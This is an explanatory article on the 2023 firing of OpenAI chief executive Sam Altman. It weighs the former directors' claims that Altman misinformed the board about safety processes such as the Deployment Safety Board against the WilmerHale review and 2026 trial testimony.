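# What OpenAI's Board Knew About Safety Processes Before It Fired Sam Altman

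## The board, its job and OpenAI's safety reviews in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation, and a nonprofit still controlled it when ChatGPT made it famous. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI named its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as his temporary replacement (OpenAI 2023, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*). The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*), which it said had hindered it in doing its job. Five days later Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were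 leaving the board.

Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have since publicly explained their reasons. They say that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. OpenAI's later board has said that safety was not the reason for the firing. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of the board's unusual purpose and of the safety reviews, though there is little public information about the reviews.

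### A nonprofit in charge of a company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than they expected to raise in donations. OpenAI announced in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it had created a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for first-round investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, which states OpenAI's mission, came before their own financial stake.

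By 2023 OpenAI's legal structure had more layers, which *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces. The nonprofit owned a company whose only role was to exercise control. That company was the general partner of the for-profit partnership, meaning the partner that runs the business while the others supply money. It also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, held 49 per cent but had no vote on the board that governed it. Investors in that subsidiary were warned that it would be wise to think of their money as something close to a donation.

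Directors of any corporation owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty in its interest. In an ordinary company, that roughly means the interest of the shareholders. At OpenAI, as Aprill and colleagues explain, the duties ran to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to delay a profitable product because nobody had tested it properly would therefore have been doing the job, and arguably the most important part of it. OpenAI's 2019 rules also favored the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

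Aprill and colleagues are sympathetic to the directors who fired Altman, but they caution that even the most careful structure achieves little unless directors carry out their duties. They thought Altman had gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge. They wrote within weeks of the events and relied on press reports, so their account is informed opinion about the structure but weak evidence of what Altman told anyone. OpenAI has since rebuilt the structure. Under the arrangement it announced on 28 October 2025, described in *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 per cent of a public benefit corporation and appoints its directors.

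### Who sat on the board

The membership of OpenAI's board changed during this period. It shrank from nine directors when ChatGPT came out to six by the time it fired Altman.

| Director | Position | 30 November 2022 | 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Executive: chief executive | Yes | Yes, until his dismissal that day |
| Greg Brockman | Executive: president | Yes | Yes; he quit that day |
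| Ilya Sutskever | Executive: chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside: chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside: technology entrepreneur | Yes | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Outside: policy researcher at Georgetown University | Yes | Yes |
| Shivon Zilis | Outside: executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company | Yes | No |
| Reid Hoffman | Outside: investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | Yes | No |
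| Will Hurd | Outside: former US congressman | Yes | No |

The right-hand column is reliable. AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* listed Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the directors who remained after the firing, and Altman and Brockman make six. The November 2022 membership is harder to establish, and reporters have got it wrong. Gupta (2024), in *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*, named the same six people as the board that had not heard about ChatGPT in advance, but they were the board a year later. Zilis was certainly still a director at the launch. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, a courtroom diary by an Oakland television station, Brockman testified in 2026 that she left when Musk started his own AI effort, which was in 2023. (He also said she joined in 2020, although OpenAI's own list of March 2019 already includes her.) Hoffman is on the 2019 list too. By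 the usual account, he and Hurd both stepped down during 2023, which brings the number of directors at the launch to nine.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the three executives on the board, ran the company and did not need to be briefed on a product their own staff were building. The claim that "the board did not know" can therefore only be about the outside directors, who did not work at OpenAI and depended on others for news of it. When ChatGPT launched, they held six of the nine board seats and could outvote the executives if they all agreed. By November 2023, when the board fired Altman, only three of the six directors were outsiders, so they needed an executive's vote, which Sutskever gave them.

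### The Deployment Safety Board

The most important safety process in this dispute was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft ran together to review powerful models before either company released them. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

The two companies described the DSB in papers for the British government's AI Safety Summit, both dated 26 October 2023, three weeks before the firing. According to *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), the DSB's processes began in 2021. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably covers its use inside another product. Teams prepared detailed documents for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with adversarial testing (deliberate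 attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside evaluations where appropriate. After the joint review, Microsoft separately reviewed how the model would behave in the finished product.

*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) was shorter and in one respect stronger, because it said the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The DSB dealt only with release and had no say in whether to train a model. OpenAI called GPT-4, which it released to the public in March 2023, "the first eligible deployment".

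If GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for DSB review, then the model behind ChatGPT in November 2022 did not qualify, and ChatGPT's launch skipped no required DSB review. Any obligation to tell the outside directors about that launch would therefore have come from something other than the DSB's rules. The rules are less clear for models that came after GPT-4. Neither company published the thresholds in these papers or explained whether an improved version of an approved model, or a new feature built on it, had to go back to the panel. The papers therefore can't be used to check Altman's reported claim that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed no DSB review.

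The DSB's decisions may not have bound Microsoft. OpenAI wrote that the panel approves decisions "by either party", which implies that it could presumably withhold approval from Microsoft. Microsoft described the panel's work only as review and never stated that the panel could stop a Microsoft product. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper relaying an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. One breach does not prove that the decisions were never binding, but it suggests that nothing in the arrangement physically or contractually stopped Microsoft from going ahead. Neither company's paper mentions any penalty for doing so.

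The most important omission for the board is that the DSB sections of the two papers include no duty to tell OpenAI's directors what the panel had approved or refused, or whether someone had bypassed it. An omission from a short paper for a foreign government is weak evidence that no such duty existed, but what OpenAI did next makes it somewhat stronger. In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI published a new safety framework. Under it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), an advisory group would send its safety reports to the executives and the board, and the board could reverse the executives' decisions. It would have been strange to present this as new if the directors had already been receiving the DSB's reports routinely.

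Neither company's account covers who sat on the DSB, how many members it had, how it voted, what its thresholds were, what would happen if Microsoft ignored it, or whether it had to report to OpenAI's directors. Both papers describe the DSB as it stood in October 2023, and Microsoft wrote that the companies were still refining the process. The rules may have been looser or less settled a year earlier.

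### From the launch to the return

Most of the dates below are undisputed. The least precise is the date of the India test, in which Microsoft released an early GPT-4 to some users there. Fortune (2023) reported in February 2023 that people in India seemed to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before the rest of the world. The dates for the days after the firing come from *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

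| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
| Months before February 2023 | Some users in India meet an early GPT-4 through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. |
| February 2023 | Microsoft opens the new Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited set of users. A New York Times columnist publishes a conversation in which the chatbot declares its love for him. |
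| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| During 2023 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd leave the board, which shrinks to six. |
| July 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft join other companies in voluntary safety commitments at the White House. |
| October 2023 | Two OpenAI executives describe their experiences with Altman to outside directors. Toner publishes a co-written paper that touches on how ChatGPT's release put pressure on competitors. |
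| 26 October 2023 | The companies' papers for the British summit describe the DSB. |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo. |
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman. Murati becomes interim chief executive, and Brockman resigns. |
| 19 November 2023 | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the streaming service Twitch, replaces Murati. |
| 19 to 21 November 2023 | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threaten to quit unless Altman returns. |
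| 21 November 2023 | Shear's tenure ends with an agreement on Altman's return. The new board consists of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |

During his few days in charge, Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him proof of wrongdoing by Altman. So even the man the directors had just appointed did not feel he knew what they had against Altman, and much of the later argument has been an attempt to fill in what the board left out that week.

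### What kinds of evidence there are

Nearly everything known about these events comes from people who took part in the quarrel, and they have spoken in very different settings.

Interviews are the most accessible source, and Toner gave the best-known one to the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. Gupta reported that she accused Altman there of withholding information for years and in some cases lying outright to the board. She knows first-hand what reached her as a director, but she is a poor witness to what Altman intended and no better than anyone else on what he may have told other directors in private. She was not under oath, nobody questioned her on Altman's behalf, and she had an unpopular decision to defend, though none of that makes her wrong.

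Taylor answered Toner by citing the WilmerHale review, the law firm's inquiry into the firing, which OpenAI's board had commissioned. He said it had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the basis for the decision. OpenAI's official summaries give the public this conclusion without the interviews and documents behind it, and the company has an obvious interest in the wording it chose. The conclusion is also about the directors' motives, and Taylor's statement to the podcast did not address whether they had received true information about safety reviews.

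When reporters first asked about the India test, a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the model was not GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not confirm that it was GPT-4 until The New Yorker had published its investigation. The company's on-the-record denial was less reliable than the reporting it denied, which relied on unnamed sources. Since readers cannot check who an unnamed source is or why they are speaking, it seems reasonable to treat an anonymous report as a lead, and to give it much more weight once a party with reason to deny it has conceded it.

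Sworn testimony is the best evidence available, and until 2026 the public had almost none of it. Most of it came from depositions in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, in which witnesses answered questions under oath before trial from lawyers for both sides. KTVU reported that Musk's lawyers played video of several depositions in court and that the judge told jurors to treat them like live testimony. A witness who lies in a deposition risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyer can challenge weak points in the testimony. Still, the lawyers choose which clips the jury sees, and the witnesses were recalling events from two or three years before. When a former director repeats under oath what she had already told a podcast, her testimony also doesn't independently confirm her earlier account.

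Some of the most quotable phrases in press coverage of the trial come from the lawyers. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it to Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it in those words. The judge had told the jury that lawyers' questions are not facts, so McCauley's deposition is a better source for what she said.

### The trial and what it decided

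Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 after giving the organisation about $38 million. His suit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity into a commercial business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk had launched a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued to hold back a rival. He would gain from any testimony that made Altman look dishonest. That is a reason to look closely at how his lawyers selected and framed the clips, but it has no bearing on whether the witnesses in them were telling the truth.

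AI safety came up constantly at the trial, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, wanted the lawyers to stick to Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that she warned them early on: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Testimony about the 2023 board was allowed because it touched on Altman's credibility and on how the nonprofit governed the company. Nobody set out to establish which safety reviews had taken place for each release and what the directors had heard about them.

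On 12 May 2026, Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", according to KTVU. He attributed the affair to misunderstandings that he regretted, and accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down. The defence also called Zico Kolter that day, a computer scientist who oversees safety on OpenAI's present board. He testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter became a director in August 2024, so his testimony doesn't show what the outside directors were hearing in 2022 and 2023.

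On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine-person jury found for OpenAI on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The two sides had disputed when the time limit began to run for Musk. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known of and supported plans for a for-profit arm years earlier and had waited to sue until OpenAI became a serious competitor. Musk argued that suspecting a theft is different from seeing one, and that the breach became clear to him only with Microsoft's 2023 investment. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

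Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury ruled Musk had failed to sue within the legal time limit, and that the judge then dismissed the case. The jury therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had misled his board about the safety reviews, and the verdict contains no finding on it. Headlines that week said the jury had sided with Altman, but the verdict does not show that jurors believed him over the former directors. Musk announced that he would appeal.

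## The former directors' case: the board could not rely on what it was told

Because there is no verdict on Altman's honesty, the case against him still depends on the people who removed him and the documents they had at the time. Their first and shortest account is the announcement of 17 November 2023, which Fan and Nguyen quote in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The board said that "a deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman was not consistently candid with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

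The directors gave no example and did not mention safety. Toner and McCauley said more in May 2024, when they published a joint essay in The Economist. Toner's podcast interview, recorded some weeks earlier, came out two days after the essay. The jury watched their depositions on 6 and 7 May 2026.

### The argument in steps

Neither of them has set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

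1. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and that included overseeing how safely the company built and released its models.
2. The outside directors could do this only if true information reached them, and most of their information came through Altman.
3. Over several years Altman withheld information or gave them false information, sometimes about the company's safety processes.
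4. He had an innocent explanation for each occasion, but the directors could not believe all the explanations together.
5. A board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot oversee the company, so it had to replace him.

Hardly anyone disputes the board's purpose, and Toner's description of it in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, 2024) matches what OpenAI announced in 2019.

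The board's dependence on Altman matters more. McCauley testified that when she became a director in November 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure because she thought it could resist pressure from investors. But according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news outlet that covered the trial, that structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". If the information he passed on was wrong, the outside directors could hold a majority of the votes and still not know what they should be voting on.

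David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who run it, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important duties, and that they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He also said it would be unacceptable for Altman to have failed to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. He answered on the assumption that its lawyers would prove their facts, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman did fail in this way. It does suggest that dismissing a chief executive whose information the board cannot rely on is fairly ordinary nonprofit practice.

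### What Toner said about the safety processes

Toner gave the podcast four examples, though she said she couldn't share them all. She said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She said he gave them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a research paper that displeased him, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

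She said that Altman, on multiple occasions, "gave us inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to judge whether the processes worked or needed changing.

She complained both that OpenAI had only a small number of formal safety processes and that Altman had described them inaccurately more than once. The first complaint would reflect badly on the company even if he had described every process perfectly. "Inaccurate" is a more careful word than "lying", which she used about the research paper, because a person can give inaccurate information through ignorance or haste. The second complaint is still more serious than the one about ChatGPT. Altman could defend his silence about a launch by arguing that the directors had no need to know, but if he told them something untrue about a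 safety review, he would have to show that it was an honest mistake.

Listeners in May 2024 could not test Toner's one example that was directly about safety, because she named no process, date or particular statement. The Deployment Safety Board is the most likely subject, since it was the main formal review that OpenAI and Microsoft had described in public, but she did not mention it in the interview. She also did not explain why she could not share the rest. The host said only that she had been advised to keep quiet during the internal investigation. Toner and McCauley were no more specific in their Economist essay, where they wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols".

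Toner's deposition added a little. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, a newsletter's digest of the trial, reported her as saying that the board often learned of big OpenAI news from Twitter and not from Altman, so her complaint was about a pattern and not only about ChatGPT. Lopatto (2026), live-blogging the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner said making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, and that she described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The second remark shows that by the time she testified she had some idea of how the reviews had worked and how they had changed. A director needs that knowledge before she can call what she was told inaccurate, though Toner may have gained it only after the events.

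### Why the innocent explanations were not enough

McCauley testified more about kinds of behaviour than about single events. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which The Mendocino Voice listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by OpenAI's senior leaders. She described "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The board was also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy the dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the phrase in its title, which Musk's lawyer later put to Altman, to McCauley's recorded testimony. In The Mendocino Voice's fuller account, though, she was passing on what staff had told the board about the culture, not what she had seen from inside the company.

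Toner explained how doubts like these could last for years without anyone acting on them. She said Altman could always offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for each episode, saying why it didn't matter or why somebody had misunderstood. All four directors who fired him eventually concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

This argument relies on several episodes taken together, so its strength depends on how they are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four awkward episodes has a 70 per cent chance of an honest explanation. If the episodes are unrelated, the chance that all four explanations are honest is only about 24 per cent. But they could share an innocent cause, such as a fast-growing company being badly organised or a chief executive being careless about what he passes on. Multiplying the probabilities would then understate the chance that all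 four explanations are honest. The directors' sample may also have been lopsided, because people who have come to distrust a colleague remember his misleading answers better than his accurate ones. Nobody has published a list of the times Altman told the board the truth.

These objections weaken the charge of lying more than they weaken the directors' conclusion, because wrong information about safety reviews hinders a board's oversight just as much when it comes from a careless chief executive as from a dishonest one. But the remedy depends on whether the chief executive is careless or dishonest. Directors can work around carelessness by asking for written reports on fixed dates or hearing from the staff who run the reviews. These measures are far less useful against someone who intends to mislead them. Toner said the board had been trying to improve its structures and processes before the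 autumn of 2023. To justify replacing Altman instead of fixing the reporting, the directors needed some reason to think he would not change.

### How suspicion became a decision

They got that reason mostly in October 2023, when two executives, whom Toner did not name, began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. By her account, the executives said they could not trust him, described a toxic atmosphere and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence. They also did not believe he could or would change, so they saw no point in giving him feedback. They supported their account with screenshots and other documents. Toner added that both had since tried to play down what they said.

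The sworn evidence points to Sutskever and Murati as sources for the board's case against Altman. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, partly public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had talked to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo about Altman, and that either D'Angelo or all three then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Toner said in her own deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that Murati did not want to explain to her team what part her conversations had played in the board's decision.

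The result was the Sutskever memos. The one about Altman, Exhibit 19 in Sutskever's deposition, was 52 pages long, a figure Sutskever accepted when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it to him. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board. The public portion of the deposition doesn't include that memo's length, and any page count covering both memos will be higher than 52.

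On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another, and said the appropriate action was termination. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Toner similarly said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them once he suspected the plan.

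Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Had Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd still been directors in November, the same memo might have led to nothing. So the October conversations can't fully explain the timing. Toner's paper, which much of the press treated as the trigger, explains it even less well, because the quarrel over it came in late October, when she says the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman.

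Secrecy also limited the directors' inquiry. The memo named people they might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He had not spoken to several of the people in his own stories, and he told OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that it hadn't occurred to him. He later called the process rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. The directors could reasonably fear that wider interviews would alert Altman, but the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement seems to have consisted largely of weighing what a few insiders had given them.

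### What the memos contained about safety reviews

One section of the Altman memo, beginning on the fourth page, concerned the DSB and GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever headed it "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Mira Murati and Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive. The other sections that the lawyers took him through were about management: Altman's departure from his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator, executives played off against one another, and what Sutskever called subtle retaliation against Murati for her feedback.

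Before they voted, the outside directors had a written allegation, in the memo's DSB section, that Altman had been dishonest about a safety review. This is important evidence for the former directors, who first spoke publicly about safety processes six months after the firing. It rules out the simplest version of the suspicion that they added safety to the story later to make their decision look better.

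Toner told the podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever's memo does not prove this, because in it he accuses Altman of lying to Murati, a member of Altman's own staff. A director who believed the allegation would have good grounds to doubt anything Altman said about the DSB, but that is an inference from how he treated a colleague.

Sutskever admitted that his own knowledge was also second-hand. The screenshots in the section all came from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. On whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, he said: "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in matters like this, and now regarded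 second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

Murati has since given first-hand testimony, in a recording that the jury saw on 6 May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and somebody else "completely the opposite". She said that he had at times deceived her and others, and she repeated under oath her complaint about GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB. Her testimony makes the memo's safety section much stronger than it was in 2023. But the memo and the testimony are still largely one person's account of what Altman said, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations of it.

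### What the former directors do not claim

Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that Toner blamed the firing on a pattern of dishonesty that had worn away the directors' trust. She rejected the theory, common in the days after the firing, that the board had seen an alarming technical advance. Neither she nor McCauley has claimed that OpenAI had built or released a dangerous model. Toner's remark that the review methods had become less slapdash also suggests she did not think they had let a disaster through.

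The former directors do not claim that one breach of a safety process caused the firing. Safety processes were one of Toner's four examples, and they are not a separate category in the reported version of McCauley's testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* similarly summarised the former directors' evidence as saying that they removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. OpenAI's later board has relied on this point to argue that the firing was not about safety.

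Honesty mattered so much to the former directors because of safety. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit had any meaningful oversight of the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". In The Economist, she and Toner concluded from their experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and was never a director, raised a more practical version of the same concern when she told the jury about a model that had reached users before the DSB reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the risks were still small, with safety processes "we know are being followed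 reliably".

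## OpenAI's case: the firing was not about safety

OpenAI's main argument is about the directors' motives, so the company can make it without defending its safety reviews. Much of the support comes from the board's side. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner, after stepping down, wrote on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. When Shear took over as interim chief executive, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

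Within five days of firing Altman, the directors had agreed to his return, which also supports OpenAI's case. Marcus defends the directors in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, but even he accepts that they "did not see an absolute safety issue" that would have required ending the company. They would hardly have given OpenAI back to Altman to save it if they had thought he was about to release something dangerous.

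### What WilmerHale examined and found

OpenAI's most important evidence is the WilmerHale review. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to conduct it. Neither director had taken part in the decision to fire Altman. D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to fire him and kept his seat, was not on the committee.

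OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the 2023 board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the directors, along with other issues the lawyers identified. As described, this inquiry was much broader than the directors' own, which had relied heavily on what Sutskever and a few others gave them.

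WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to the firing. The directors believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. WilmerHale found that they had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Altman also rejoined the board.

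*Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) emphasised the criticism of the directors, but some of the WilmerHale review's findings favoured them. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith". WilmerHale also found that the directors' announcement of 17 November, which said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, had "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. OpenAI's own summary therefore supports the view that this was the directors' real reason and not a cover for some other quarrel. OpenAI could have left this out if it had only wanted to discredit them.

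### What the denial covers

OpenAI relies most on WilmerHale's finding about safety. Taylor repeated it in slightly different words to the podcast that had interviewed Toner, and Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) includes his statement. Two days after making it, he and Summers published a broader version in The Economist, in reply to Toner and McCauley's essay.

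| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's summary of the review | The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" |
| 28 May 2024 | Taylor's statement to The TED AI Show | The decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security" |
| 30 May 2024 | Taylor and Summers in The Economist | The findings "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement" |

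The March summary and Taylor's statement to the podcast address why four directors voted to fire Altman. They do not establish whether what he had told the directors about safety reviews was true. Similarly, a building owner might dismiss a manager for misreporting fire inspections because the owner no longer believes the manager's reports, without having any reason to think the building is about to burn down. One could fairly say that the dismissal did not arise from a fire hazard, but the tenants still would not know whether the inspections had taken place.

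The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024). Besides product safety and security, WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as reasons for the firing. Toner had complained instead about what Altman told the board, which is not on that list. Mowshowitz called the conclusion "technically correct" and thought Taylor's statement came close to corroborating her. The second claim goes too far, because Taylor confirmed only that the directors had lost trust in Altman, which can happen even when a chief executive is honest.

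So both sides' statements can be true. The directors may have fired Altman because they no longer believed him, without fearing any particular product, and some of the statements they doubted may have been about safety reviews.

The two accounts become harder to reconcile if "product safety" covers more than whether a product is dangerous. Toner gave safety processes as one of her examples, and the memo that the directors read before voting had a section on the DSB. Sutskever also testified on 11 May 2026 that he was concerned Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). This is a reporter's paraphrase, but Sutskever was one of the four people whose motives WilmerHale was describing. His testimony fits the narrow claim that no unsafe product prompted the firing, but not the broader claim that the firing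 had nothing to do with safety, which is how OpenAI's supporters tend to read the finding.

### The reply by Taylor and Summers

In The Economist, Taylor and Summers went further than the March summary by rejecting Toner and McCauley's account of what had happened at the company. They added that both women had given "ample input" to the review and that the committee had considered it carefully. Their conflict with the former directors is real but vague, because the main passages, as quoted by readers in the comments on Mowshowitz's post, do not identify a statement about safety reviews that Taylor and Summers considered false.

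Taylor and Summers denied that "any kind of ai safety concern" had "necessitated" replacing Altman. This is broader than the summary, which had mentioned only product safety and security. But it is also a weaker claim, because a concern can contribute to a decision without making it necessary. Taylor and Summers had heard the lawyers' briefings, so they may have had good grounds for the broader wording, but those grounds don't appear in the published findings.

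They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) presented this as their response to the allegations of a toxic culture of lying and psychological abuse. Their account is first-hand evidence from two people who had run large institutions and knew what a board needs to hear, but it concerns a different board in a different period. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that a chief executive whose last board had just fired him over his candour would naturally be forthcoming with the next one.

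The rest of the reply was mostly about the present. Taylor and Summers pointed to a new safety committee and to OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they also agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation. None of this is evidence about what the outside directors heard in 2022 and 2023.

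Another commenter found a better argument for Altman in the March summary. Lying to a board would surely mandate removal, the commenter reasoned, so if WilmerHale found that his conduct did not mandate removal, it presumably found no lies. This has some force, since it is hard to imagine lawyers choosing that phrase after establishing that a chief executive had repeatedly lied about safety. But OpenAI did not publish the standard WilmerHale applied. A board that catches its chief executive in a lie can usually either dismiss him or supervise him more closely, and the lawyers' finding that the directors had "broad discretion" suggests they saw this as a choice. Altman could also have given inaccurate information without lying, which would not have required his removal.

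The DSB allegation was in Sutskever's memo, so it was presumably among the complaints that WilmerHale examined. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether the allegation was true.

### Altman's answer under oath

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May 2026 by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. According to DW, Molo also asked whether he had misled people in business, and Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo said that this was not his question and asked again, and Altman answered, "I do not think so."

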